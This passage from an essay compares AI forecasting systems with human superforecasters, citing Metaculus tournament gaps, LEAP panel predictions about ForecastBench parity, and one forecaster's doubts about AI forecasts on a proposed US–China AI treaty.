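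*The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also by Good Judgment, calls for people and AI to answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules. Metaculus's tournaments come close to this. Wilson reports that the best AI systems trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Good Judgment correctly replies that Metaculus's professionals are not its own superforecasters, but this doesn't explain why the gap shrank so much when AI was compared with new human forecasts.

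In results published in February 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems reached approximate parity in July 2026. All three groups' forecasts were probably too late again, but superforecasters were the closest, unlike on the XPT's benchmarks. Several superforecasters doubted that beating the score would mean much, since AI does best where data is plentiful.

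### AI forecasters on unfamiliar questions

Whether forecasting skill carries over between kinds of question is now a question about AI systems as well as people. In July 2026, Alexander judged that the best AI systems were slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and slightly worse at everything else. By November, Alexander considered AI at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). Researchers still needed to learn how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

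Alexander had already met this problem in July, after asking two AI forecasting systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, did not accept these numbers, arguing that the question was too unlike those on which the systems had a proven record, and that AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. Alexander admitted that this looked bad, having expected other people to be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts.
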